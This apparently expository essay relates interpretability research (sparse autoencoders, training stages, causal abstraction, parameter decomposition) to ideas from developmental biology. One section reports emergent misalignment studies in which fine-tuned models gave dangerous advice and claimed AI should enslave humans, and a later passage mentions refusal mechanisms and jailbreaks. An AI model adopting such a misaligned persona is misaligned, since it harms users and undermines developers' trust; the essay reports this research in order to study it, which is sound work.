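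A circle of weekdays does well on both. Wherever we put the axes, a day's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the two coordinates are never independent. Also, no straight line passes close to most of the days.

For the eggs and cubes, the test shows that the plane of *u* and *v* is not a single feature, but it doesn't determine which two features the plane contains. The four objects lie at the corners of a square in this plane. If they are equally common, colour and shape vary independently, so the plane is reducible into those two features. But it is also reducible along axes turned by 45 degrees, one running from blue egg to red cube and the other from blue cube to red egg. Every object lies on one of these axes and at zero on the other, so the two features never occur together.

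Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features in GPT-2 by grouping an SAE's latents by direction into 1,000 clusters and reconstructing the activations from one cluster at a time. When they ranked the clusters by a combined score, weekdays came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. They could not say whether the other high-scoring clusters were features they had failed to interpret, or why they had not found more features like the weekdays.

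Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and that in practice it gives only a degree of reducibility. Armbruster and colleagues' first objection therefore applies to it, because the same network might get a different score on different texts. In GPT-2 the weekdays form a circle, but the model correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, so finding the circle does not show that the network uses it for calendar arithmetic.

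The method also assumes that latents for one feature point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that this is not always enough to find a curved feature. They group latents by how often they are active together, using a model that physicists developed for magnets. Latents that jointly represent a whole curve tend to be active at the same time, while latents that each cover one stretch of it tend to be active at different times. Their activity is related in both cases, and in tests on artificial data the resulting groups matched the curves built into the data. On real models, SAEs often mixed the two arrangements, with many overlapping latents and no clear division of what each one represents.

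If the latents for different stretches of a curve can't vary independently, they probably belong to a larger unit, like the two halves of the nose. We can learn little about that unit by counting its latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents all representing the same circle. Each extra latent slightly reduced the training loss, so an SAE might keep dividing a common circle instead of learning a rarer feature.

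### Changing an activation directly

Within a single layer, an intervention can make almost any direction look independent. Researchers can add a direction to an activation without changing the readings along directions perpendicular to it, whether the added direction represents colour or nothing meaningful. If features share neurons and their directions are not quite perpendicular, pushing along one also changes the readings of others, but that reflects how the layer stores them. Measuring the effects on later layers and the output is a more informative test.

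Engels and colleagues ran such a test on the weekday circle in two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which answered 31 and 29 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. They replaced the part of the activation in the plane of the circle with another day's position, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer did.

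The circle was therefore enough to carry the day of the week. But because the researchers had averaged away the rest of the activation, the experiment couldn't show whether changing the day would have left other features as they were. In another experiment, they placed the activation at many points inside and outside the circle, and found that the model's answer depended on the angle. If the horizontal and vertical coordinates were treated as two features, one could be changed while the other stayed fixed, but this would usually change the angle, and so perhaps the day, because the angle depends on both coordinates.

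Steering with a single latent is often ineffective or unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because the latent may cover only one stretch of a curve. Adding more of its direction then pushes the activation off the curve, to a place ordinary inputs never reach. Moving smoothly along the curve requires changing several latents at once.

### Editing one fact

Researchers can also change the weights directly. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed one matrix of weights in a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The method did well on tests of whether the model gave the new location when the question was phrased differently, and whether its answers about similar subjects stayed the same.

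Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found side effects using a stricter check in *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models*. When they put a sentence stating the edited fact in front of questions about other subjects, the edited models gave far more wrong answers. For example, an edit meant for one landmark also changed answers about others when the text mentioned the first.

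Edits can also change too little. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether 5,000 edits also changed the facts that depend on them. For example, an edit that gives someone a new parent should also give them new siblings. The editing methods they studied often failed to make such changes.

The unwanted changes look like pleiotropy, while the missing ones suggest that "one fact" was the wrong unit. A person who understood that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome would also change their answers about how to get there from the Louvre and what language the ticket sellers speak. The edit seems to have changed something narrower than the fact as we would state it, such as the link between the words "Eiffel Tower" and the name of a city, and also something broader, which affected other landmarks. A better editing method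 might still change the link alone, so these failures don't show that the link lacks quasi-independence.

### Narrow training, broad change

Ordinary training can also change far more than researchers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. When they then asked it about other topics, its answers sometimes included dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways its developers did not want, while the original model gave no such answers.

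In a control experiment, a model was trained on code with the same kinds of flaw, but the users had asked for that code to teach a computer security class. This model showed no comparable misalignment, so a model can learn to write insecure code while the rest of its conduct stays much the same. In the main experiment, training must have also changed something else, which spread to other subjects.

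In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE to compare the activity of a model's latents before and after the extra training that made it misaligned. One latent that had become more active also responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations made such answers rarer. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour also largely restored it.

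On this account, training moved the model towards a kind of character who writes insecure code, gives bad advice and has alarming views about humans. This resembles *eyeless*, where one change produced a whole eye with its parts in order. But the traits could change together either because the persona is one feature with many effects, or because the same change to the weights happens to alter several separate features. Wang and colleagues found several other latents that could also increase misalignment, including some for sarcasm, which makes it less certain that there is a single persona feature.

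Researchers can choose between these descriptions by trying to produce one effect without the others. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful advice about one subject and added a penalty for changing their answers on other subjects. The resulting models were misaligned mostly on that one subject. Training without the penalty produced broadly misaligned models, which fitted the training data better and were less sensitive to random changes to their weights.

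Harmful advice on one subject is therefore quasi-independent of general misalignment by Lewontin's definition, because there is a way to change one without the other. The two are closely tied by Wagner and Altenberg's standard, because ordinary training tends to move them together. Both descriptions are correct, but Lewontin's is the relevant one for deciding whether a model could in principle have one fault without the other, while Wagner and Altenberg's matters to someone about to train a model on a narrow set of examples.

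Conditional evolvability suggests a more direct experiment, holding the persona fixed to see what training can still change. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They identified directions linked to misalignment and removed them from the activations while training models on insecure code. The models learned the coding task about as well as before but gave roughly a tenth as many misaligned answers. Insecure coding therefore kept most of its freedom to vary while those directions were held fixed. The researchers had to interpret the directions to choose them, so the experiment separates insecure coding from those directions as a group but doesn't show whether the group is one feature or several.

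## Do features form as separate units during training?

Two features that can change separately may not have formed separately. Biologists call a part of an organism a developmental module if it forms through its own process, largely unaffected by what happens around it.

### Limb buds

An arm or a leg begins as a limb bud, a small bump of tissue on the side of the embryo. The biologist Rudolf Raff used limb buds as an example of developmental modules. If an experimenter grafts a limb bud onto another part of an embryo, it can still grow into a recognisable limb. The bud needs nourishment from its new surroundings, but it already has most of what it needs to make a limb.

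Modules that develop separately do not always vary independently. Left and right arms grow from separate buds, and an injury to one bud can leave the other unharmed. But both buds use the same genes, so a mutation that lengthens one arm usually lengthens the other. Parts that do not develop separately can also vary almost independently, as Weber showed by breeding flies to change a tiny, arbitrary patch of a wing that grows as a whole.

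Development still affects which variants appear. When frogs evolve fewer toes on their hind feet, they lose toes from the big-toe side, while salamanders lose them from the little-toe side. Both groups lose the toes that form last in the embryo.

### What corresponds to development?

Networks build features on two timescales. In a single pass from input to output, each layer computes features from those in the layer before. During training, the weights change until the network can compute those features. Either process could correspond to development.

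If we compare embryonic development to a single forward pass, the weights again correspond to the genome, and later features depend on earlier ones, as later structures in an embryo do. But a forward pass leaves no lasting structure behind, so it is more like a body's functioning than its development.

Training resembles the development of an embryo. It starts from random weights and ends with specialised parts that last, and what happens early affects what can happen later. The main weakness of this analogy is that an embryo inherits instructions that worked for its ancestors, while a network learns nearly everything from its data. Training also resembles evolution. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, compare the slope that training follows towards lower error with the fitness landscape of evolutionary theory, which shows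 how well each possible variant would do.

Training is the better counterpart here because we want to know whether a feature forms as a unit, and only training produces lasting features. The single pass is more useful for asking what a feature does once it exists. The drawback of choosing training is that changes to the weights then correspond to both heredity and growth. A biologist can compare an embryo with its ancestors, but an ordinary training run has no separate record of ancestry.

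### Stages and specialised heads

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed a language model with about 3 million weights through training. The model consists mainly of two layers of attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers divided its training into five stages.

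| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model predicts the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some heads start to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

Induction heads help a model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", they raise the probability of "cat". They rely on heads in the first layer that record which token came before each token, and researchers call this combination an induction circuit.

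Hoogland and colleagues did not set the boundaries between stages by looking for skills. They used the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the error constrains the weights. In the simplest case, the volume of nearby settings of the weights whose error is within ε of the minimum is

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

Suppose there is only one weight, *w*. If the error is *w*², it stays below ε when *w* is between −ε^½ and ε^½, so λ is ½. If the error is *w*⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is ¼. The researchers estimated λ throughout training and divided training into stages at the points where λ levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure, and found them in every stage but the last.

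The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed it, so relying on those alone would date the circuit's origin too late. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that other models go through the same stages.

These stages describe a whole model, and many features could form in each. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimated λ separately for each of the 16 attention heads. The heads' curves over training began alike and then diverged. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions, such as attending to the previous token or memorising common sequences.

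But heads could also change function. One first-layer head predicted a set of common sequences at step 8,500 and later helped a second-layer head match nested brackets. If we treated each head as a feature, we would have to say that this feature turned into a different one. It seems better to think of a head as tissue that can take on different functions.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for units that might spread across several heads. They measured how the error on each token in its context varied with small changes to each head's weights, much as biologists measure gene activity in each cell. They then plotted tokens with similar patterns close together. As the induction circuit formed, tokens that completed repeated phrases separated from the rest. Tokens that followed runs of spaces also split off, forming a previously unnoticed structure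 that the researchers call a "spacing fin".

The fin does not seem to depend on just a few heads, so a structure can form as a unit without a dedicated component. Four models trained from different starting weights developed similar maps, even though different heads were responsible. However, the mapping method can distort distances, and the fin may be largely due to a tokenizer that often treats spaces as separate tokens.

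Sometimes the stages of training don't match the units that researchers describe. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) found that models trained from different seeds went through the same sequence of stages, first learning where to put symbols such as "=". Later mechanisms emerged more gradually, and the study suggests that models learned some of them together because they perform similar functions. If so, researchers might count several mechanisms in the finished network that formed as one during training.

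### Following latents through training

A crosscoder can track latents across checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved partway through training, because it uses one dictionary for all of them. If each checkpoint had its own SAE, it would be hard to match latents at step 1,000 to those at step 10,000, since separately trained SAEs learn partly different latents. In a crosscoder, each latent has a single strength for a given input but a different direction at each checkpoint. If its direction has almost no length at a checkpoint, the latent is practically absent there.

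Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some latents were present in the random network and faded during training. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Some of these appeared abruptly and others gradually, and most lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints.

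Simpler latents tended to appear earlier in training. In the larger model, latents that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000–5,000, while induction latents mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Across 100 latents, however, a language model's complexity ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with the time when each latent was strongest.

A crosscoder makes a latent easy to follow through training, partly because it is built on the assumption that the latent remains the same thing throughout. Ge and colleagues found that most latents' directions after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their directions before it. Each is still a single latent in the crosscoder, because its activation on a given input is the same at every checkpoint. This is reasonable if we identify a feature by what activates it, but less so if we identify it by its direction.

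A latent's history can show that it is a compound even when its final state does not. Suppose the model that classifies eggs and cubes learns the colour direction *u* at step 1,000 and the shape direction *v* at step 5,000. A latent for red cubes would first point along *u*, with a length of 1. At step 5,000 it would turn by 45 degrees and grow to √2 to represent *u* + *v*. Separate latents for colour and shape would each appear once and then stay the same. Because a crosscoder is trained to give sparse descriptions, it could still use the compound latent, but a researcher who saw that latent form in two steps would have reason to divide it. This evidence would be missing if the network learned colour and shape at the same time.

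A feature can also form at one time and become useful at another. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured how much each latent contributed to Pythia 1B's choice of verbs that agree with their subjects, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. For a latent that responds to the word fragment "man", 52% of the total effect across the three checkpoints came at the first, 1% at the second and 46% at the third. If we dated features by their effects, we might conclude that this one had disappeared and formed again. The researchers also found that more general latents, such as one for plural nouns that refer to people, tended to replace latents for particular fragments.

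Another difficulty is that a model may represent something before it can express it in its output. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the readout, the last set of weights, which turns a model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. At step 512 of training Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the activation whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model's choice between singular and plural verbs was still at chance.

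He and colleagues also fitted a single dictionary to the readout weights at 32 checkpoints. In three Pythia models, the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, about when Ge and colleagues saw latents begin to form. Both studies used Pythia models, so this is not independent confirmation. How latents appeared to develop also depended on which checkpoints the researchers included. In Pythia-1B, 24% of readout latents peaked early and decayed, but only 0.02% did when the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256.

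A feature may begin to form before even a probe can detect it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked 12 language tasks with a geometric measure called Concept Energy. In 11 tasks for one Pythia model and 9 for another, this measure peaked before a probe's ability to decode the concept rose most steeply. So the date we give for a feature's origin depends on whether we measure geometry, decodability or behaviour, and these dates can differ even if the feature forms as a single unit.

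### Are skills learned in discrete pieces?

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that networks learn skills one at a time, and that each skill, which they call a quantum, is either fully learned or not learned at all. They wanted to explain why a model's average error falls smoothly as the model grows or trains for longer, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly.

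Their explanation is that useful skills differ greatly in how often they are needed. Suppose the *k*th most common skill is useful for a share of predictions proportional to *k*^−(α+1). If a network has learned the *n* most common skills, the share of predictions that need one it lacks is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(\alpha+1)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If α is 0.4, doubling the number of skills removes about 24% of the error that further skills could remove. Thousands of small jumps therefore add up to a smooth curve.

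Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The error on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the separate subtasks into the data.

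In real language models, the error on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens depends on several quanta, as height depends on many genes. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test from such curves, because it can explain a sudden drop by one quantum or a gradual drop by several.

Michaud and colleagues therefore also used gradients to look for quanta inside a language model. The gradient for a prediction lists how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. If two predictions have similar gradients, the same changes would improve both, which suggests that they rely on the same part of the network. Grouping predictions with similar gradients produced groups that corresponded to coherent behaviours. However, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that these quanta often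 do not match skills that people can interpret. They could still be real units, since a network's units may have no human name. A more serious problem is that similar gradients in a trained model show that two predictions share weights now, but not that the model learned to make them at the same time.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) used gradients to study how a model learns. The researchers trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped examples by how the error on them fell over time. This separated the digits of the answer but missed carrying, as no group was more than 51% carries. When they split the error by direction of change in the weights, they also found groups for carrying. Gradients can therefore reveal learning that ordinary error curves don't show, at least when researchers know what skills to look for.

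Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) extend the theory in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They propose that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by how often the skill is needed. In one experiment with 64 artificial tasks, the network learned common tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The drop in average error was 22.6 times as broad as the typical drop on a single task.

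In another experiment, the answer was 1 unless two hidden bits were both 1. A network that has learned only one of the bits can determine the answer when that bit is 0, which is half the time. When it is 1, the answer depends on the other bit, which leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the average is half a bit. For one such task, the network's error paused near this level before falling again. The network had therefore learned the task as two units, at different times. If it had learned both at once, the error curve would have shown only one drop. Minniti and colleagues point out that a sudden improvement on a task doesn't show whether a network has learned one reusable computation or several together.

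Changing how often the network saw each task also changed the order of learning. When simple tasks and the tasks that could build on them were about equally common, the network learned the simple ones first. When the complex tasks were five times as common, it learned most of them first, apparently by a more direct route. So the same set of tasks may lead to different units in different training runs, and a list of what a network can do is not enough to identify its units.

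It is also unclear whether quanta explain why real models improve smoothly. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta theory usually underestimates how fast error falls with training time. The study proposes a "Domino" model, in which skills are still discrete but learning one affects when the next begins. The Domino model's predictions seem closer to published results, though the study does not claim that the model fully describes them.

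### Why would a network become modular?

Evolution does not always produce modules, even when the problem has natural parts. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved simulated circuits to solve logic problems. Circuits with a fixed goal usually evolved tangled designs. When the goal kept switching between problems that combined the same subproblems in different ways, the circuits evolved a separate module for each subproblem. They could adapt to a new goal by rewiring the connections between modules.

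Clune, Mouret and Lipson found another cause of modularity in 2013. They evolved small networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of a simple artificial retina. The networks became more modular when connections were penalised, because links within a part were more useful than links across the whole network. Under this explanation, modularity can arise as a side effect of limiting connections, even if the goal never changes.

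Neither cause clearly applies to a large language model. Its training text contains many tasks with shared subproblems, which resembles Kashtan and Alon's changing goals. But each training step averages over many examples, so the network has to do well on the whole mixture instead of adapting to one goal after another. Training often discourages large weights, but it rarely includes a penalty for each connection like the one Clune and colleagues used.

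Erden and Faltings argue that ordinary training leaves networks with little structure. When examples pull a weight in different directions, the weight ends up at a compromise value. If researchers train the network on a new task alone, nothing protects what it learned before, and its performance on the old task falls sharply. The long-lived latents in Pythia are compatible with this, because the mix of Pythia's training text stayed similar throughout.

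Modules are also less useful to a network if they can't be reused elsewhere. In sexual reproduction, genes from two parents can work together because members of a species build their bodies in much the same way. But two networks may store the same information along different directions, so a part moved from one to the other would produce signals that the other couldn't use. Parts of a single network also adapt to each other. He et al. found that Pythia-1B's readout from step 1,000 worked better on activations from step 256 than the readout from step 256 did. Later in training, each activation worked best with the readout from the same checkpoint or a nearby one.

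There is reason to expect some shared units, though, because a network with limited capacity can save space by learning a computation once and using it for many tasks. Damage to that computation would affect all of those tasks, as in pleiotropy, so sharing could make the network's abilities less independent.

### What would show a separate origin?

A feature can appear at a clear point in training without being a developmental module. Two features can appear together because the model learns both from the same kind of text, and one feature can appear slowly because useful examples are rare. Raff's example suggests a stronger test, which is to change the feature's surroundings and see whether it still forms in the usual way.

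For the egg-and-cube model, we could train one copy on eggs of both colours and another on eggs and cubes that are all one colour. If each copy developed the usual direction for the property that still varied, colour and shape would have separate origins in this sense. If the colour direction formed normally only when shape also varied, it would depend on learning about shape, even if the two were independent in the finished network. We would also have to check that any copy whose direction did not form normally had been trained on enough useful examples.

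Some experiments partly address this question. Minniti and colleagues changed the frequency of tasks and found that the order of learning changed, but their tasks were artificial. He and colleagues trained small language models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. Each time the readout's learning rate was quadrupled, the typical readout latent peaked in half as many steps, going from step 128 to 64 to 32. Researchers can therefore change when the readout develops, but speeding it up also changed the activations that it reads. The readout also contains many latents, so this result doesn't show that any one feature forms independently.

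The induction circuit would be a good place to try the stronger test in a language model. Researchers could remove repeated phrases from the training text and see whether the heads that attend to the previous token still formed. If they did, those heads would form independently of induction, and the network would later build induction from them. If they formed poorly or not at all, even though they might help predict common sequences, we would have reason to treat them and the induction heads as one developmental unit.

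## Does a feature's causal role fix its boundaries?

Researchers recognise induction heads by their role in helping a model continue repeated phrases. This suggests that a feature might be whatever plays one role in producing the network's output, regardless of how it formed. But biologists who identify traits by function end up with far too many traits, and identifying a network's features by their role leads to the same problem.

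### Removing, replacing and amplifying

Researchers test a direction's role by changing how strongly it is present and observing the output. They can remove it by setting its reading to zero or to an average (ablation), replace its reading with one from another input (patching), or amplify it (steering). In the layer that represents eggs and cubes, a red cube has the activation *u* + *v*. If we remove *u*, only *v* is left, so later layers receive information about the object's shape but not its colour. If we replace the reading along *u* with that of a blue object, the activation becomes −*u* + *v*, and the answer should change to "blue cube".

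A clear effect shows that the direction matters, because we changed nothing else in the layer, but it doesn't show that the direction is one unit. Suppose the layer has another direction, *n*, that later layers ignore. Subtracting 2(*u* + *n*) from the activation for a red cube changes the answer to "blue cube" just as subtracting 2*u* does, although half of what we subtracted has no effect. Subtracting 2(*u* + *v*) instead changes the answer to "blue egg". Someone who ran only that last experiment couldn't tell whether they had changed one feature or two.

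Joshi and colleagues argue that if changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses requests, we know only that intervening there affects refusal on the prompts we tested, not that we have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the same change will work on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). The experiment leaves several explanations that it can't distinguish, though a different kind of intervention might. They compare this to examining two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet can tell them apart.

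### Matching a network to a program

A more demanding test covers several roles at once. Researchers write a simple program that they think the network follows, and match each of the program's variables to part of the network. They run the network on one input, but replace the value of one matched part with the value it has on another input, and make the same swap in the program. If the program and the network give the same answer for every variable and every pair of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network.

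Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural program first checks whether the objects in each pair are the same, then checks whether the two results agree.

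In a small network for this task, each object is a 0 or a 1. Two neurons in the first layer compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), so both are 0 if the first pair matches, and one is 1 if it doesn't. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair, and later layers compute the answer. We can match the program's variable for the first pair to the first two neurons and test that match with a swap.

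| Run | First-layer neurons | Program's variables | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | same, different | no |
| B: inputs 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | different, same | no |
| A, with the first two neurons from B | 1, 0, 0, 1 | different, different | yes |

Neither original input produces a yes, but the swap does in both the program and the network. This is good evidence that the first two neurons signal to later layers whether the first pair matches.

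Trained networks rarely match a program this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, researchers found no set of neurons that matched the program's variables, but did find a match after rotating the layer's axes.

Swaps can also reveal a difference between two pairs of axes for the eggs and cubes that correlations can't. Engels and colleagues' test could not choose between the axes for colour and shape and the tilted axes, which run from blue egg to red cube and from blue cube to red egg. Suppose we replace a red cube's reading along the first tilted axis with a blue cube's, which is 0. The red cube's reading along the second is already 0, so the activation becomes zero, which represents no colour and no shape. A program with the tilted axes as its variables would need an extra rule for this case, which no picture produces, whereas a program with colour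 and shape as its variables would not, because every swap gives one of the four objects.

So we have a reason to prefer colour and shape to the tilted axes, but only if we prefer the program with fewer rules. We can't determine from the swaps whether there are two variables or one, because a program with a single four-valued variable for the kind of object also passes if we match that variable to the whole plane.

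### How many explanations pass?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a network has only one such explanation, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They began by looking for circuits, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value was consistent with the neuron's activation. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations, or more than 45,000 in total.

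The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two programs for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answers yes if either is true. The researchers then looked for groups of neurons that matched each program's intermediate steps and passed every swap. They found 159 matches, including some for each program. Because the two programs have different intermediate steps, treating those steps as the network's features would give a different list for each program.

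Larger networks had more explanations. Among networks with at least one, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

The circuit counts probably overstate the problem. Circuits can share most of their parts, and the intact network may not rely on a circuit that computes XOR in isolation. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed swaps in the intact network. But XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so there are few cases in which an explanation could fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number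 of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that.

A network with a richer task might therefore have fewer explanations, but nothing suggests it would have only one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either, and Méloux and colleagues ask why we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node.

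### How flexible can a mapping be?

Méloux and colleagues matched the programs' variables only to groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues also allow rotations, and the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if we allow any reversible mapping, almost any program that solves a task is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves it.

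Sutter and colleagues think the proof's assumptions are reasonable for most networks. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that leads to it. The first means that an activation identifies its input, so a flexible enough mapping can assign to each activation the values the program's variables would have for that input. The second means that, for any swap, some activation will make the later layers give the program's answer. The mapping can include a table of these activations, even if the network never computes anything like the program's variables.

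The theorem shows only that such mappings exist, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find them by training. They tested Pythia models on sentences that the model has to complete with a name, such as "Juana" when Kristi gives something to Juana. Their program has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With complicated mappings, the program matched the models almost perfectly on these swaps, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task at all. Rotations came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model.

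In these experiments, the mapping had learned to do the task, so the match revealed little about the model. One sign of this is that a mapping trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with different names. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the results with rotations are more informative, but say they can't justify this formally. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they can learn part of the task.

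### Can a rock run a program?

Philosophers encountered this problem long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if running a program requires only a mapping from physical states to the program's states, then almost anything runs any program. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states. We could label those states as the steps of a long division and claim that the rock is doing the calculation.

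The usual reply is that only some mappings should count. David Chalmers argued that each of the program's variables must correspond to a separate part of the system, and that these parts must affect each other in the way the program requires, including for inputs that never occur. The rock fails this test because it has no separate part for each digit and would have warmed up the same way whatever numbers we wanted to divide.

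Sutter and colleagues' result is harder to answer this way. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the mappings in that result do give each variable a separate part once we redescribe the activations, and those parts respond correctly to swaps. Chalmers's conditions specify what the system must do under a mapping, but we also need to restrict the mapping itself.

Geiger and colleagues give a simple example of what a mapping can hide. A system works out the answer to the two-pair task in a single step. It also checks whether the first pair matches, but never uses the result. We can calculate whether the second pair matches by combining the answer with the unused check, so we can redescribe the system as one that checks both pairs and compares them. The redescription is accurate, but to change the result for the first pair, we have to rewrite the rule the system uses to calculate its answer. In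 the network in the table, we only had to change two neurons.

Geiger and colleagues accept that such a system runs the program in a minimal sense, but they deny that this always explains its behaviour. We usually want an explanation to let us predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by checking each pair and comparing the results, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too. A mapping that works only for the inputs we used to find it gives us no basis for such predictions, and Sutter and colleagues' mapping failed in this way when the names changed.

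Another reason to favour rotations comes from the network itself. The next layer begins by multiplying the activation by its weights, so it can read any direction in one step. If researchers need another multi-layer network to extract a variable, the next layer probably can't use that variable in the form they have found. But a rule that allowed only rotations would miss some real structure. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks trained to repeat sequences. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the size of the activation. If a symbol appears twice in a sequence, both occurrences lie on the same line, so no rotation can separate them.

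### Dividing the weights

Another way to limit the mappings is to divide the network's weights, which help carry out the computation, instead of its activations, which are the results. Braun and colleagues introduced this approach, called parameter decomposition, in 2025. They looked for components that add up to the network's original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

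In their method, each component was as large as the whole network, and researchers had to guess in advance how many components an input would need. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoided both problems. They divide each matrix of weights, *W*, into small pieces:

$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads the incoming activation along one direction, *V*, and adds to the layer's output along another, *U*. A helper network estimates how much each piece matters for a given input, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

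$$m=g+(1-g)r,$$

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with *g* = 1 always keeps its full strength. A piece with *g* = 0 can have any strength from nothing to full, and the network's output should stay the same whatever the strength is.

This test is much stricter than switching off all the unneeded pieces together. Suppose two pieces have opposite effects that cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so the method counts both as needed. The test also rules out a trick that would make any decomposition look good. We could invent a separate piece for each input that gives the right answer for that input alone. But the test can also switch on the pieces for other inputs, which would usually spoil the answer.

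Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested their method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered those mechanisms in every case, including when a network had more features than neurons or spread one mechanism over several layers. Braun and colleagues' earlier method had struggled with two of these networks.

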